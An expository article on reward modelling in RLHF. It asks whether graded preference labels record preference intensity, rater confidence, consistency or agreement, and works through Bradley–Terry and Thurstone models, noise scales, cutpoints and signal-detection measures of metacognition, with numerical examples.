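# Separating preference intensity from rater confidence in reward modelling

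## Graded preference labels and the quantities they may record

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the reward. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty that keeps it close to the original model. RLHF relies on comparisons because people often find it far easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

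Many projects ask raters to choose the better of two answers and to grade that choice, for example as "slightly better" or "much better". A graded preference label is the choice and the grade together. The wording leaves unclear what the grade measures. One rater may pick "slightly better" because the two answers hardly differ, and another because they differ a lot but it is hard to tell which one is right.

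### How comparisons become rewards

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. In the common design, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the network reads the prompt and the answer, and a small linear layer turns its internal state at the final token into a single number. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open language models of that name, states that Meta's own raters supplied about 1.4 million comparisons and that the developers made only one pass over the training data because longer training led to overfitting.

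The raters never supply a reward, only choices, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that A beats B to A's share of the total, $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. If each strength is the exponential of a reward, $p = e^{r}$, this becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

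Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the reward gap, $r_A - r_B$. Adding 10 to every reward would not change any prediction, so a reward is meaningful only relative to another reward.

Training looks for the rewards under which the raters' actual choices are most probable. For one comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

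$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Suppose the model gives answer A a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. The gap is 1, and the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. If the rater chooses A, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$, and training widens the gap. If the rater chooses B, the loss is $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and training narrows the gap with a much stronger update. Widening the gap to 2 would reduce the loss for a choice of A to about 0.13.

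Now suppose a hundred labels exist for this pair and 73 of them favour A. The average loss is lowest when the gap is $\log(73/27)$, which is again about 1. So the gap is a restatement of how lopsided the choices are. If all hundred favour A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and the labels on that pair set no upper limit to it. (Real datasets rarely look like this. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, note that they typically hold a single comparison per pair, so the gap for any one pair depends heavily on what the model has learned from others.)

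The formula also does not specify whose probability it describes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) treats it as the share of the whole population that would prefer A, with each label a random draw from that population. It could equally describe the chance that a particular rater picks A on a particular day.

The next stage of RLHF maximises the average of these same rewards across prompts, so one gap of 5 counts as much as five gaps of 1. This treats the reward as an amount of value, although training fitted it to the odds of a choice. The loss does not guarantee that the reward measures value well.

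### Four things a grade could mean

The loss above does not use grades, and developers who collect them sometimes drop most of the information. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3's raters marked four levels of preference, but that training merged the top two and discarded comparisons at the other two. Other methods put the grade into the loss, either as a margin (an amount subtracted from the reward gap, so that training pushes for a wider one) or as a soft label (a target probability between 0 and 1). Choosing between these methods requires an assumption about what the grade records, which could be any of at least four quantities.

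Preference intensity is how much better the rater thinks the preferred output is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the difference between the utilities of the two options. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) uses a comparative version, in which the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D when $r(A)-r(B) > r(C)-r(D)$. The two pairs may answer different prompts, so intensity has to mean the same thing for a poem as for a tax question, and raters may not use a label like "slightly" that consistently.

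Rater confidence is the probability, in the rater's own judgement, that the preferred output is the better output. This follows the leading theory in psychology, which defines confidence as the probability that a decision is correct, though *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* describes mixed evidence on whether people's reports fit that definition. A choice between two poems may have no correct answer, but people still reflect on such choices and can say how sure they are, as *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* observes. For matters of taste, "the better output" can perhaps mean the one the rater would still choose after more thought.

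A rater's consistency is how often they make the same choice when shown the same pair again. Researchers can measure it by repeating the question, so raters don't have to report it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, had ten participants judge 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of the pairs. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) for pairs they had first graded "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) for those they had graded "slightly better".

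That difference is only weak evidence that grades carry information about consistency. With groups this small, a difference of 15 points could easily arise by chance. The scale also had a middle option, "about the same", and raters who switched to it counted as not repeating their preference. "Slightly better" is one step from that option and "much better" is two, which would by itself produce some of the difference.

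Agreement is the share of raters who prefer the same response, so a single rater can only guess at it. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would think the response better. A rater who follows this instruction is forecasting other people's choices, so the grade records neither how much better the response is nor how sure the rater is that it is better.

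### Two pairs that come apart

Two invented pairs illustrate the differences. Pair P consists of two identical answers, except that one contains a spelling mistake. The rater notices the mistake and has no doubt that the clean version is better, but the improvement is tiny. Pair Q consists of two long answers that recommend different doses of a drug, one of which would probably harm a patient. The correct answer is far better than the other, but the rater has no medical training and cannot check which one is correct, so their choice is close to a guess.

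| Quantity | Pair P (spelling mistake) | Pair Q (drug dose) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference intensity | Small | Large |
| Rater confidence | High | Low |
| Consistency on repetition | High | Depends on how the rater guesses |
| Agreement among raters | High | Depends on who the raters are |

The two entries for Q are unsettled because they depend on how the raters choose and who the raters are. A rater who guesses afresh each time will often switch sides, but one who always picks the more professional tone will choose the same answer every time without knowing anything more about the dose. A panel of pharmacists might agree almost completely on Q, while a panel of lay raters might split evenly or might all prefer the same fluent but dangerous answer. Consistency and agreement can therefore be high even when every rater is unsure, or when every rater is wrong.

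When the only data are choices, the Bradley–Terry model fits a large reward gap for P, because nearly everyone picks the clean version, and a gap near zero for Q if lay raters split. If the gaps reflected preference intensity, Q's would be larger. Whitfill and Slocum, whose example inspired these pairs, show that the problem arises even without rater uncertainty. In their example, an obvious spelling error and obviously dangerous medical advice would each lose nearly 100% of comparisons, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

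The underlying assumption is that judgements of every pair scatter equally widely around the reward gap. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, call this a common noise scale and replace it with one that varies by prompt. Choices can then be nearly even despite a large gap, if the scatter is also large. Research on everyday choices supports separating the gap from the scatter. Choices become more random when the options are close in value, and *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making* treats a person's certainty about those values as a separate influence on this randomness.

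### What each quantity is for

Preference intensity matters when a system has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of an AI system choosing between a risky action, which is usually good but occasionally catastrophic, and a safe one that is reliably mediocre. Ranking the outcomes from good to mediocre to catastrophic isn't enough to choose between the actions, because the choice also depends on how much better each outcome is than the next.

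Training a language model involves the same trade-off, because a change that improves some answers can make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during one training run and found that the loss had risen on 27% of the prompts by the end, even though the overall loss fell. They also prove that no algorithm that uses only choices can always select the most preferred model. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that training on plain choices usually goes badly, but their example is fairly ordinary. One model wins on two prompts out of three, with improvements worth 0.2 each, and the other wins on the third by removing a medical error, an improvement worth 100. Counting wins selects the first model, even though the second offers a much larger total improvement.

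Confidence matters when deciding how far to trust a label. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) shows the benefit with a small language model in the role of rater. The small model, OPT-125M, labelled comparisons for training a model about ten times its size. When the researchers kept only the 30% of labels in which the small model was most confident, the larger model scored 70.03 on their measure of accuracy, averaged over three sets of data. With all the labels it scored 66.70, and with human labels 65.67. Throwing away most of the data helped, at least in this setting. (The most confident labels may also have been those for the pairs that differed most, so the gain need not come from confidence alone.)

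A filter of this kind would keep P and drop Q. That is reasonable if the aim is to remove wrong labels, since the label on Q is close to a coin flip. But low confidence doesn't make Q unimportant. Because the difference between its two responses is large, it makes sense to find a rater who can check the dose.

The opposite error is to use intensity as a measure of reliability. The memory study excluded all its "slightly better" labels from training and testing because raters repeated those choices less consistently, which left 291 clear preferences. For P, that rule would discard a label that is almost certainly correct.

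Consistency helps show whether a rater has a stable preference to record. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in which people with no opinion gave answers anyway, then gave different ones when asked again months later. They propose repeating questions as one way to detect this in preference data. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues want repetition as a way to catch raters who have stopped paying attention. Preference labels have no answer key, so they compare raters' answers with their own earlier ones. A rater who consistently misunderstands the task would pass both checks, because neither tests whether the answers are right.

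Agreement among raters helps show whether a single reward can represent all of them. Raters can split evenly on a pair without any of them being unsure, if half firmly prefer a short answer and the other half firmly prefer a long one. Reward models tend to lose this information. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that they gave similar reward gaps to pairs on which raters diverged and pairs with high agreement, even when trained on every rater's label separately instead of the majority choice.

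### One grade for two situations

The Llama 2 scale mixes preference intensity with rater confidence. Raters had to choose one of two responses and then say whether it was "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The top three grades seem to describe intensity, but the lowest combines weak intensity ("negligibly better") with low confidence ("unsure").

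A rater who follows the wording will give both P and Q the lowest grade, P because the difference is negligible and Q because the rater is unsure. The two labels are then indistinguishable in the dataset. Meta's developers used the grades to measure how distinct the two responses were, setting a larger margin for distinct pairs and a smaller one for similar pairs. A small margin is appropriate for P, but for Q it trains the reward model to treat a possibly dangerous dose and a safe one as about equally good.

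The accuracy figures in *Llama 2* do not show how often the grades recorded intensity and how often they recorded confidence. On Meta's safety test set, the safety reward model predicted the rater's choice 94.3% of the time for "significantly better" pairs, 76.3% for "better", 65.7% for "slightly better" and 55.3% for the lowest grade. The helpfulness model's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 54.7% over the same grades on its own test set. Raters also agreed with each other more on the more distinct pairs. These results would be expected if the grades measured confidence, but also if they measured intensity, since small differences are often hard to see.

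The figures suggest that the lowest grade contained few pairs like P. A spelling mistake is easy to spot and raters nearly always prefer the version without one, so a competent reward model should predict those choices far more than 55% of the time. The grade more likely held a mixture of pairs with no real difference (raters had no option to declare a tie) and pairs like Q, where the difference may be large but the rater could not tell which response was better. Accuracy close to 50% is compatible with any proportion of the two.

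## When the size of a preference and the certainty of it can be told apart

Whether data can separate preference intensity from rater confidence depends on how noisy the judgements of a pair are and whether the noise is the same for every pair. Psychologists described this mathematically in the 1920s, and their account still underlies how reward models learn from choices.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

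In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, a method for turning the share of people who choose one thing over another into a distance on a scale. He assumed that the impression a thing makes varies from one look to the next, scattering around a most common value. He took that value as the thing's position on the scale and called the width of the scatter its discriminal dispersion. In his model, people choose whichever thing makes the stronger impression at the time, so they sometimes choose the one with the lower position.

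If the impressions follow a normal distribution, the law is

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r_{12}\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

The left side is the distance between the two positions. The term $x_{12}$ is the share of choices for the first thing, converted into standard deviations (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). The dispersions are $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the errors in the two impressions. The square root is the noise scale of the comparison. Dividing both sides by it shows that the share of choices depends only on the distance divided by the noise scale.

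The correlation between errors explains how a rater can have little idea how good either answer in pair P is and still be almost certain which is better. The two answers differ by one spelling mistake, so a rater who overrates one will overrate the other by almost the same amount. Suppose the rater's judgement of each answer has a dispersion of 2. If the errors were unrelated, the noise in the comparison would be about 2.8, but with a correlation of 0.995 it falls to 0.2.

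In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932), Thurstone compared two simplified versions of the law: Case III, which lets the dispersions differ, and Case V, which makes them all equal. He also proposed a criterion for choosing between them. He had earlier applied Case V to a group of people who each judged a pair only once, in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), where he called the dispersions "ambiguities". Preference datasets also usually pool single judgments from many people, so the scatter includes differences between people as well as one person's changes of mind.

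The Bradley–Terry model is close to Case V but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out the model's assumptions about raters, which make it what economists call a random-utility model. Every response has a fixed utility, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between a rater's biases for two responses follows the same logistic distribution for every prompt and pair. Sun and colleagues point out that the constant that scales the noise can be absorbed into the utilities. This is harmless if all pairs share one constant, because it only changes the units of reward. If the constants differ, absorbing them stretches some reward gaps and shrinks others.

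### Why choices alone are not enough

With $q$ for the prompt-specific noise scale of Khorasani and colleagues, the choice probability becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{q}\right).$$

A gap of 1 with a noise scale of 1 and a gap of 3 with a noise scale of 3 both give $\sigma(1)$, the 73% in the earlier example. Collecting more choices on either pair would make the estimate of that 73% more precise, but we could never tell from those choices which combination of gap and noise scale produced it.

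*Equally Often Noticed Differences* (Thurstone, 1927) gives an example of equal preference rates for unequal differences in excellence. Specimens A, B and C increase in excellence, and each has a dispersion 1.5 times that of the one before. B lies above A by one of A's dispersions, and C lies above B by one of B's, so the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B. People would still prefer B to A and C to B 71% of the time each. Comparing C with A would hardly help reveal the unequal distances. Thurstone's figures imply that C would win 84.5% of those comparisons, while equal dispersions fitted to the two 71% results imply 86.6%. Distinguishing these two rates would take over a thousand judgements.

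A larger set of specimens can be used to separate the distance between specimens from the noise, provided that each specimen keeps the same dispersion in every comparison and the errors are uncorrelated. Five specimens form ten pairs, which give ten shares of choices but only eight unknowns (five positions and five dispersions, minus two because the zero and unit are arbitrary). Reward modelling rarely has data like this because, as Sun and colleagues note, a given response typically appears in just one comparison. Comparing many responses to the same prompt would not help either if the noise comes from the prompt (perhaps because the question is ambiguous), since doubling the prompt's noise scale and all its reward gaps leaves every choice probability unchanged.

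A reward model trained on choices estimates the ratio of the preference gap between two responses to the noise in raters' judgments. Its output measures preference intensity only if that noise is the same for every comparison.

### From scatter to confidence

A similar ratio determines how sure a rater should be. Suppose a rater has the impression that A is better by $x$ and knows that such impressions are typically wrong by about $s$. If the rater had no earlier expectation about the pair, their belief about the true difference centres on $x$ with a spread of $s$. Preference intensity is $x$. Confidence is the probability they give to the true difference being above zero, which depends only on $x/s$.

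If $s$ is the same for every pair, confidence rises with intensity and either can be calculated from the other, so a grade for one is also a grade for the other once the cutpoints are converted. If $s$ varies between pairs, the same intensity can occur with any level of confidence above 50%.

The two invented pairs from the previous section show how far apart they can be. Let the belief about each difference be normal, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for P, and a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 3 for Q, the pair with different drug doses. Writing $\Phi$ for the normal counterpart of the logistic function, the confidence is

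$$\text{P: } \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{0.5}{0.2}\right)=\Phi(2.5)\approx 99\%, \qquad \text{Q: } \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1.5}{3}\right)=\Phi(0.5)\approx 69\%.$$

The expected difference is three times as large for Q, yet the rater is much less sure of the choice.

Some decisions, such as where to use an expert's time, require both the expected difference and the confidence level. Suppose an expert could reveal the true difference before the rater chose. For Q, the expert would overturn the choice 31% of the time, and the average gain over all cases would be about 0.59. For P, the average gain would be about 0.0004, so the expert's time is over a thousand times more valuable on Q.

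A rater who knows that most differences are small should discount a noisy impression. If true differences have a standard deviation of 2 around zero and a rater's impression is 2, the best estimate is 1.6 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but only about 0.6 when it is 3. An honest answer to "how much better?" therefore gets smaller as the pair gets harder to judge. Intensity and confidence are still different numbers, but a rater's best estimate of intensity already partly reflects doubt.

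A rater can also be unsure and still answer consistently, as with the rater who always picks the more professional tone. Repeating the question measures only the errors that change between occasions, but the rater's doubt should also reflect the errors that stay the same.

### Errors when the difference is fixed

Experiments on everyday choices contradict the assumption that all comparisons are equally noisy. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) propose that a comparison is hard when it involves large trade-offs. In their model, the probability of choosing the better option depends on the difference in value between the options divided by how much they differ feature by feature.

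In one example, each option has three features that count equally. Option $y$ scores 3, 15 and 5, a total of 23. Two other options each total 26, so both beat $y$ by 3. The first scores 10, 7 and 9. Its scores differ from those of $y$ by 7, 8 and 4, a total dissimilarity of 19, so the ratio of value difference to dissimilarity is $3/19$, or about 0.16. The second scores 3, 14 and 9. Its total dissimilarity from $y$ is only 5, so its ratio is $3/5$, or 0.6. The model predicts that people will make more mistakes when comparing $y$ with the first option, even though the value difference is the same.

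To test this, Shubatt and Yang asked people to choose between phone plans for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew. One plan was always cheaper, so the researchers could count mistakes and knew exactly what each one cost. A straight line fitted to 662 of these problems gives an error rate of about 32% when the ratio is near 0 and about 6% when it is 1, which means one plan is at least as good as the other on every feature. For the two options in the example, the line would give error rates of about 28% and 16%.

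The relationship between the ratio and the error rate did not change when Shubatt and Yang controlled for the difference in cost, so it was not simply due to plans with a small ratio costing nearly the same. Over the same range of ratios, participants' average estimate of the chance that they had chosen wrongly fell from about 25% to 13%, and this relationship did not change after the control either. The result for errors was similar when participants had to pick the lottery that paid more on average.

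These results make equal noise hard to defend as a general assumption, and Shubatt and Yang warn that uneven noise can distort estimates of preference intensity based on choice rates. However, phone plans have at most four numerical features, while there is no agreed list of features for a page of medical advice, so the results don't establish how much noise varies between pairs of AI answers. The direction of the effect still seems likely to carry over. Two drafts that differ by a sentence should be easier to compare than two answers that take different approaches, even when the better option is better by the same amount in both pairs.

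### What repeated grades add

Grades can separate gap from noise where choices cannot, if raters use them consistently. Suppose a rater prefers A when their impression of the difference is above 0, and says "much better" when it is above 2. The cutpoints are then 0 and 2, with a matching one at −2 for judgements that favour B. If all raters share these cutpoints on every pair, the two situations that both gave 73% produce different distributions of grades.

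| Grade | Gap 1, noise 1 | Gap 3, noise 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 27% | 58% |
| A slightly better | 46% | 15% |
| B slightly better | 22% | 11% |
| B much better | 5% | 16% |

The top row comes from $\sigma((1-2)/1)$ and $\sigma((3-2)/3)$. With more noise, more impressions are far from zero on both sides, so strong preferences for B also become more common.

The calculation also works backwards. Converting a share $p$ into log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, undoes the logistic function. The log-odds of preferring A equal the gap divided by the noise, and the log-odds of "A much better" equal the gap minus 2, divided by the noise. Subtracting one from the other removes the gap:

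$$\text{noise} = \frac{2}{\text{log-odds of preferring A} - \text{log-odds of ``A much better''}}.$$

The noise is $2/(1-(-1)) = 1$ for the left-hand column and $2/(1-\tfrac13)=3$ for the right-hand column. The log-odds of preferring A are 1 in both cases, so multiplying them by the noise gives gaps of 1 and 3. The cutpoint of 2 only sets the unit. If it were unknown but the same for both pairs, the calculation would still show that the second pair had three times the noise and three times the gap.

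Telling the size of a preference from its certainty takes several grades for each pair. With twenty grades per pair, the difference between 27% and 58% is only about twice its standard error. If a dataset has one grade per pair, analysts have to pool pairs that seem alike, which means assuming which pairs have similar noise.

The harder requirement is that raters share their cutpoints. Suppose a lenient rater says "much better" as soon as the impression exceeds 1. On a pair with a gap of 1 and noise of 1, this rater would use the top grade half the time. The formula would then put both the gap and the noise at 2, twice their true values.

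The method fails completely if raters set their cutpoints in units of their own noise. Such a rater says "much better" when the impression is at least twice the size of the typical error for that pair. The upper cutpoint is then 2 for the pair with noise of 1 and 6 for the pair with noise of 3. The share of "A much better" is $\sigma(-1)$, or 27%, for both pairs. The shares of the other grades match too, so the formula gives a gap of 1 and noise of 1 for each pair. Collecting more grades of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

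A rater who says "much better" when their impression is at least twice the size of the noise is grading confidence. An impression of that size corresponds to a probability of $\sigma(2)$, or 88%, that A is really better, so "much better" means "I am at least 88% sure". A rater who keeps the cutpoint at 2 reward units for every pair, whatever the noise, is grading intensity. The units of the cutpoints therefore determine what the grade measures, and the random-utility model does not specify them. Khorasani and colleagues derive one training objective from thresholds in reward units and another from thresholds in noise units.

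They also prove when known thresholds determine a prompt's noise scale. Each comparison has a score, equal to the reward gap minus a known threshold, all divided by the noise scale. The scores determine the noise scale unless the thresholds can be written as differences between numbers assigned to the responses. For example, three responses might have thresholds of 1 for the first against the second, 1 for the second against the third and 2 for the first against the third. Assigning 2, 1 and 0 to the responses reproduces all three thresholds, so the noise scale remains unknown. If all three thresholds are 1, no such numbers exist. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third then cancels every reward and leaves −1 divided by the noise scale.

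The cutpoint calculation works for the same reason, since it uses one pair with two margins, 0 and 2. One comparison with one margin is never enough to separate the size of a preference from its certainty. The theorem also takes the scores as given, but raters supply only choices and grades, so someone would have to estimate the scores from those.

Another approach avoids grades and asks people to compare differences, such as whether A's advantage over B is larger than C's advantage over D. In 1955, Suppes and Winet showed that if a person's ordering of differences satisfies certain consistency conditions, it determines a utility scale up to the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature. This gives "how much better" a precise meaning without reference to probability. But their theory assumes consistent judgements, and people will make errors when they compare differences, just as they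 do when they compare answers.

### Consistency, confidence and the value of choosing

So far we have described noise by a single width. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of errors. In its model, a person facing two options starts with no reason to favour either, receives some information, updates their beliefs correctly and chooses the option with the higher expected value.

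Chambers and colleagues compare three measures of how hard a choice is. Randomness is how close the choices come to an even split when the same situation recurs. Confidence is the average probability, given what the person knows, that the chosen option is the better one. The third measure is the expected value of the chosen option. They prove that how two situations rank on any two of these measures does not determine how they rank on the remaining one.

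In one example, one option is worth exactly 1, and the other has a 2% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. A person who can't tell which is which picks at random, is right half the time and gets 1.5 on average. If they learn which is which, they pick the risky option every time, because it is worth 2 on average. Their choices are now perfectly consistent and worth more on average, but their confidence that they picked the better option has dropped from 50% to 2%.

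Better information can also make choices less consistent. Suppose a rater picks the more fluent answer 90% of the time when it is better and 80% of the time when it is worse, and training lowers the 80% to 60%. If both cases are equally common, the rater's accuracy rises from 55% to 65%. Confidence also rises, from 53% to 60% after choosing the fluent answer and from 67% to 80% after choosing the other. But on pairs where the fluent answer is worse, the rater's choices are now closer to an even split, so a developer who measured quality by consistency would conclude that training had made the rater worse on those pairs.

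The example that matters most for reward modelling has four equally likely situations. The better option is worth 10 in two of them and 1 in the other two, and the worse option is always worth nothing. At first the person chooses correctly in about half of the high-value cases and 90% of the low-value ones. Then their accuracy falls to 48% in the high-value cases and rises to 95% in the low-value ones. Their choices become more consistent in every situation, and average confidence rises from about 70% to 71.5%, but the expected value falls from 2.925 to 2.875. A rater who became better at spotting spelling mistakes and slightly worse at checking drug doses would show the same pattern.

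Expected value diverges from consistency and confidence because it alone weights each mistake by the value lost. These examples change the information and keep the options fixed. In a preference dataset the options change too, and Chambers and colleagues note that this strengthens the negative result.

They also give conditions under which the measures agree. If information improves only by replacing signals that lead to the wrong choice with signals that lead to the right one, without making any situation worse, expected value and average confidence rise together. Choices also become less random if, in every situation, signals pointing to the better option were already at least as common as signals pointing to the worse one. The fluency example does not meet this second condition, and the example with large and small cases does not meet the first.

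Logistic choice with one noise scale and the usual model with normal noise of equal width both satisfy all of these conditions. Lowering the noise improves all three measures at once. Many earlier papers found that the measures agree partly because their assumptions guaranteed it. If consistency and confidence rise together in a dataset, that is evidence about the raters' errors in that dataset, and other datasets may differ.

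If a person gains 1 for choosing the better option and 0 otherwise, however large the difference between the options, their average confidence exactly equals their expected payoff. Randomness can still move in the opposite direction. Many laboratory tasks score choices this way, such as judging which of two lines is longer, and in these tasks confidence is the right measure of how well someone is doing. The same is true of rating AI answers if developers care only about the share of correct labels, but not if they care more about a dangerous dose than a typo.

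The paper also identifies a question that does track expected value: how much would someone have to pay you to switch to the other option? A person who understands the question would answer with the expected difference between the chosen option and the rejected one. Averaged over situations, this difference equals twice the gain over choosing at random, so it ranks situations exactly as expected value does. In the gambling example, the person who can't tell the options apart would switch for nothing, and the one who can would want 1, which is twice the increase from 1.5 to 2. Raters with the beliefs described earlier would want 0.5 to switch on P and 1.5 on Q, although they are far more confident about P.

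The result requires payments measured in units of value. Chambers and colleagues suggest that money comes close enough when the stakes are small. In practice, uncertainty also affects the prices people name. Researchers often elicit prices by having people work down a list of amounts, and Shubatt and Yang's model predicts that people who find an option hard to compare with money will give answers too near the middle of the list. Their experiments support this. Most participants preferred lotteries such as a 94% chance of \$4.75 to lotteries such as a 19% chance of \$23.50, yet on average they put a higher price on the riskier ones. When participants valued the same lotteries in probabilities instead of dollars, they valued the safer ones more highly. A rater who cannot judge the two drug doses might name a mid-range payment for the same reason, and changing the range of amounts on the list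 could then change the answer.

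## What people report when asked how sure they are

Two raters who notice the same things about a pair of answers can give it different grades if their cutpoints differ. Signal detection theory, a standard framework in experimental psychology, separates what people can tell apart from how they choose to report it.

### Evidence, criteria and grades

Mamassian and de Gardelle (2025), in *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data*, illustrate the theory with dots that move left or right. The viewer's evidence is the true strength of the motion plus random noise. The viewer answers "right" if the evidence is above a criterion and "left" otherwise. For a preference label, the evidence is the rater's impression of the difference between the two answers, with positive values favouring A.

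Suppose that A is truly better in half of the pairs and B in the other half, always by 1 unit, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The evidence then centres on +1 when A is better and on −1 when B is. The rater's sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between these centres in standard deviations of the noise, which here is 2.

Anyone who knows which answers were better can calculate a rater's sensitivity, d′, from the choices alone. A rater with a criterion of 0 picks A in 84% of the pairs where A is better and in 16% of the pairs where it is worse. In standard deviations, these shares are 1 and −1, and their difference, d′, is 2. Another rater leans towards whichever answer appears first and has a criterion of −0.5. When A comes first, this rater picks it in 93% of the pairs where it is better and 31% of those where it is worse. These shares convert to 1.5 and −0.5, so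 d′ is still 2, and this rater can tell good answers from bad ones as well as the first does.

Confidence grades add further criteria, or cutpoints, on the same line of evidence. Suppose two raters both have a d′ of 2 and a choice criterion of 0. The bold rater says "sure" whenever the evidence is more than 0.5 from zero in either direction, and the cautious rater only when it is more than 1.5 away. If both have evidence of 1 on a pair, both choose A, but the bold rater says "sure" and the cautious rater says "unsure".

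| Over many pairs | Bold rater | Cautious rater |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 84% | 84% |
| Labels marked "sure" | 76% | 31% |
| Correct when "sure" | 91% | 98% |
| Correct when "unsure" | 62% | 78% |

The two raters are equally accurate overall, but the cautious rater is right more often on both "sure" and "unsure" labels. A developer who pooled their labels and kept only the "sure" ones would keep more than twice as many from the bold rater as from the cautious one. The developer would also discard most of the cautious rater's labels, even though the discarded ones are right 78% of the time.

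### Bias and metacognitive sensitivity

The bold rater has a bias towards high confidence, meaning they tend to give high confidence ratings whatever the evidence. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well someone's confidence ratings separate their correct choices from their mistakes. A rater can have a strong bias and still have good metacognitive sensitivity.

Fleming (2017) warns in *HMeta-d* that correlations between confidence and correctness depend on bias and task performance as well as on this sensitivity. In the example, the correlation is 0.34 for the bold rater and 0.26 for the cautious one, even though both base their grades on the same evidence.

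A better method is to look at correct and wrong choices separately. The bold rater says "sure" after 82% of correct choices and 42% of wrong ones, and the cautious rater after 37% and 4%. If the bold rater gradually became stricter, these two percentages would trace a curve that passes through the cautious rater's results, so the raters differ only in where they place the criterion. The curve still depends on d′, because someone who is good at the task also finds it easier to tell when they are right.

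Meta-d′ lets researchers assess a person's confidence ratings while accounting for how accurate their choices are. Researchers first calculate d′ from the choices. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce the person's confidence ratings for correct and wrong choices if they graded confidence on exactly the evidence they used to choose. Researchers then divide meta-d′ by the actual d′. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the evidence behind the choices.

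A third rater, also with a d′ of 2, says "sure" after 72% of correct choices and 51% of wrong ones. A person with a d′ of 1 would produce those percentages if they graded their confidence on the same evidence they used to choose, so the third rater's meta-d′ is 1 and the ratio is 0.5. This rater chooses as well as the other two, but their "sure" labels are right 88% of the time and their "unsure" labels 75%, so the confidence grade adds little. In a simulation with a d′ of 2, Fleming produced this kind of loss by adding noise to the confidence ratings but not to the choices, which lowered the ratio to about 0.64.

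The ratio can also exceed 1, for instance if a rater notices an error just after choosing and lowers the confidence rating. Mamassian and de Gardelle find such values hard to interpret, since extra information and extra noise can offset each other. They also note that meta-d′ works only when all the items are equally difficult. If some items are easier than others, people can seem better at judging their own accuracy than they are, because they are surer about the easy ones. The ratio doesn't fully remove bias either, and *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* confirms that it rises when people habitually report high confidence, though the effect is small to medium.

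Most preference data don't meet these conditions, because they mix easy and hard pairs and have no answer key. A developer could calculate meta-d′ on test pairs of similar difficulty with known answers, but the result might not hold for the other pairs.

### When there is no right answer to check

No choice between snacks is objectively correct, but people's choices can be compared with what they would pay. De Martino, Fleming and colleagues (2013), in *Confidence in value-based choice*, analysed data from 20 people who had fasted for four hours. In a brain scanner, they made 340 choices between pairs of snacks, seeing every pair twice. After each choice, they moved a pointer on a scale from 1 to 6 to show how confident they were that it was "the right one for you". Afterwards, they bid up to £3 for each snack in an auction designed to encourage honest bids.

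The difference between the bids for two snacks, a measure of preference intensity, explained on average only 17.7% of the variation in confidence. Intensity may also account for some of the other 82%, because bids are imperfect measures of how much people want a snack, and errors in them weaken the observed relationship.

People choosing between two snacks were more likely to pick the one they had bid more for when the difference between their bids was larger. This relationship was steeper for choices made with high confidence. Lower confidence also predicted changes of mind. People reversed 14.7% of their choices when they saw the same pair again. Their initial confidence averaged 211 for the choices they reversed and 340 for those they repeated, on a scale coded from 0 to 500. Confidence still predicted reversals after the researchers controlled for the difference in bids.

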